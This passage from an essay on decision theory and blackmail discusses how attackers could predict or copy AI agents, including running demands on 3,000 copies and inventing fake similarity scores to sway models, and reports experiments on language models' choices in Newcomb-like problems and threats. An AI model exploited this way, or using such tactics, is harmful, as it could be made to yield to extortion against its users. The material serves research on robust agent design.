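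Schwarz would design an agent for the world it is likely to live in. He calls blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma artificial examples, but concedes that structurally similar cases "arguably come up a lot" and did so throughout human evolution. A defender of CDT who accepts this can't dismiss mechanical blackmail as a curiosity, and has to explain how her agents will cope with threats. Schwarz proposes giving them pride. The termite letter has no obvious counterpart in everyday life.

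The rarity of these cases should matter a lot in deciding what to build. If one homeowner in a million ever met a termite sender, paying him would cost EDT homeowners an average of about a tenth of a cent each, which is too little to justify replacing a working design. But a single coherent case in which EDT recommends the wrong act, however rare, is enough to refute the claim that EDT always identifies the rational one.

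### When others can read or copy the agent

Even people routinely predict one another to some extent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging him by his reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that Newcomb-like problems are common in practice. In one of their examples, ten agents must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents stay at home unless they already expect the other nine to vote. FDT agents vote because they know that the others are reasoning as they are. The example makes it plausible that people's choices are often connected, but a blackmailer needs a good forecast of what one particular victim will do.

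Such forecasts are much easier to make about software. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so AI systems should often face Newcomb-like problems with each other and with their programmers. Someone with a program's code, like the researcher in the stock-trading cases, can run it on a demand he is considering and see how it replies. Soares and Fallenstein add that the predictor needn't be perfect, and give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them.

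An accuracy of 90% is enough to make an EDT agent pay in the termite letter case, and to make refusing the better policy in Counterfactual Blackmail. Evidential Blackmail and mechanical blackmail require higher accuracy. At 90%, an EDT trader would ignore the message in Evidential Blackmail, and paying would be the better policy in mechanical blackmail.

A blackmailer with a copy of the agent could do better than 90%. If he sent his demand to 3,000 fresh copies and every one of them paid, he could be about 95% confident that the agent pays at least 99.9% of the time. He needs roughly that rate of payment in mechanical blackmail, where he risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000.

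Most of today's AI agents run on language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy may pay where another refuses. The blackmailer's copy may also differ from the agent he wants to threaten. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that two exact copies would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, which is rare in practice. They still think it is wrong to assume that AI agents decide independently, since many already run on the same few models. Good prediction of an agent with readable code is therefore realistic, but the near-perfect prediction in mechanical blackmail still requires unusual access.

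### How language models answer such problems

The most systematic test is DTBench, Redwood Research's set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI explains that 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and the other 130 ask for the model's own view. Random guessing would score 40% on the first group. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of that group correctly. Leading models therefore understand the theories well, whichever one they act on.

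Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to agree more with EDT on the questions about their own views. EDT and FDT agree on most of these questions, so the finding doesn't mean that the models would pay on receiving the termite letter. Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer on 13 of them, and only two clearly separate ordinary EDT from the other two theories.

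When someone asks the models directly which theory is right, the strongest ones choose FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100.

In that post's main experiment, the experimenters trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The experimenters generated answers in groups of 16, scored each by how it would do on average against the others in its group, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. A defector can never score below that average, so the training favored defection, even though every player scores 0 when the whole group defects.

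The trained model was 3.4 times as likely to say CDT is the correct theory. On the 130 questions about its own views, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The experimenters call this a demonstration in a very simplified setting and don't know how large the effect would be in training commercial models.

Training on threats could have a similar effect. If developers rewarded a model for how well it did after each threat arrived, it would learn to pay whenever the payment was smaller than the damage. The main benefit of refusing is that some threats are never made, and the training data would not include those cases.

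Kundu and colleagues measured choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it was, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

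The six models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating. When similarity was high, they argued more often that two similar players would choose alike. An EDT or FDT agent could reason this way. But some models also cooperated for bad reasons. Three cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise. An adversary might therefore be able to influence such a model by inventing a correlation, much as the con artist with the termite letter could influence an EDT agent.

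An informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, asked seven models about Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The six that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. This combination fits FDT, but an EDT agent that uses the tickle defence can also smoke. The samples were tiny, and the questions' wording may have affected the answers.

In the same test, the models also faced a version in which the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched from taking one box to taking both, which the post mistakenly treats as a sign that they hadn't been reasoning from principle. EDT and FDT agents would switch too, because with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth $990.99 and taking both is worth $1,010.01. DeepSeek gave this calculation, and Grok 4 got the same figures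 but still took one box.

Researchers have also tested models on ordinary threats, where the threatener makes no special prediction. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which an agent can give in or refuse. In their running example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

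Researchers compared several ways of getting a model to treat a new kind of threat like an ordinary one. Simply instructing it to do so worked much less well than training it on examples or having it first translate the new threat into the ordinary one and respond to that. The experiment doesn't test which decision theory a model follows, but it addresses a weakness in policies of refusal, which is that somebody may carry out the threat anyway.

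### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat from an AI that didn't exist yet. A future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it, and people who foresaw this would supposedly help to escape punishment. Some readers took the threat seriously. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

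The argument gives nobody a reason to comply. The victim would have to forecast the blackmailer, which is the reverse of mechanical blackmail. She has no code to read or copy to run, so her behavior today can't depend on whether a particular future machine will really punish her. By the time the machine exists, she has already helped or not, so a machine that followed CDT wouldn't spend resources on punishing her. A machine that followed FDT would punish her only if its policy of punishing had made people in her position more likely to help, and that would require them to have predicted the policy accurately. Even if people did help out of fear, the machine would do best to punish nobody.

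If she would ignore the threat anyway, the machine gains nothing by making it. She can also imagine a different machine that punishes everyone who helped build the first one. Without evidence that one machine is more likely than the other, even an EDT agent has no reason to treat helping as good news.
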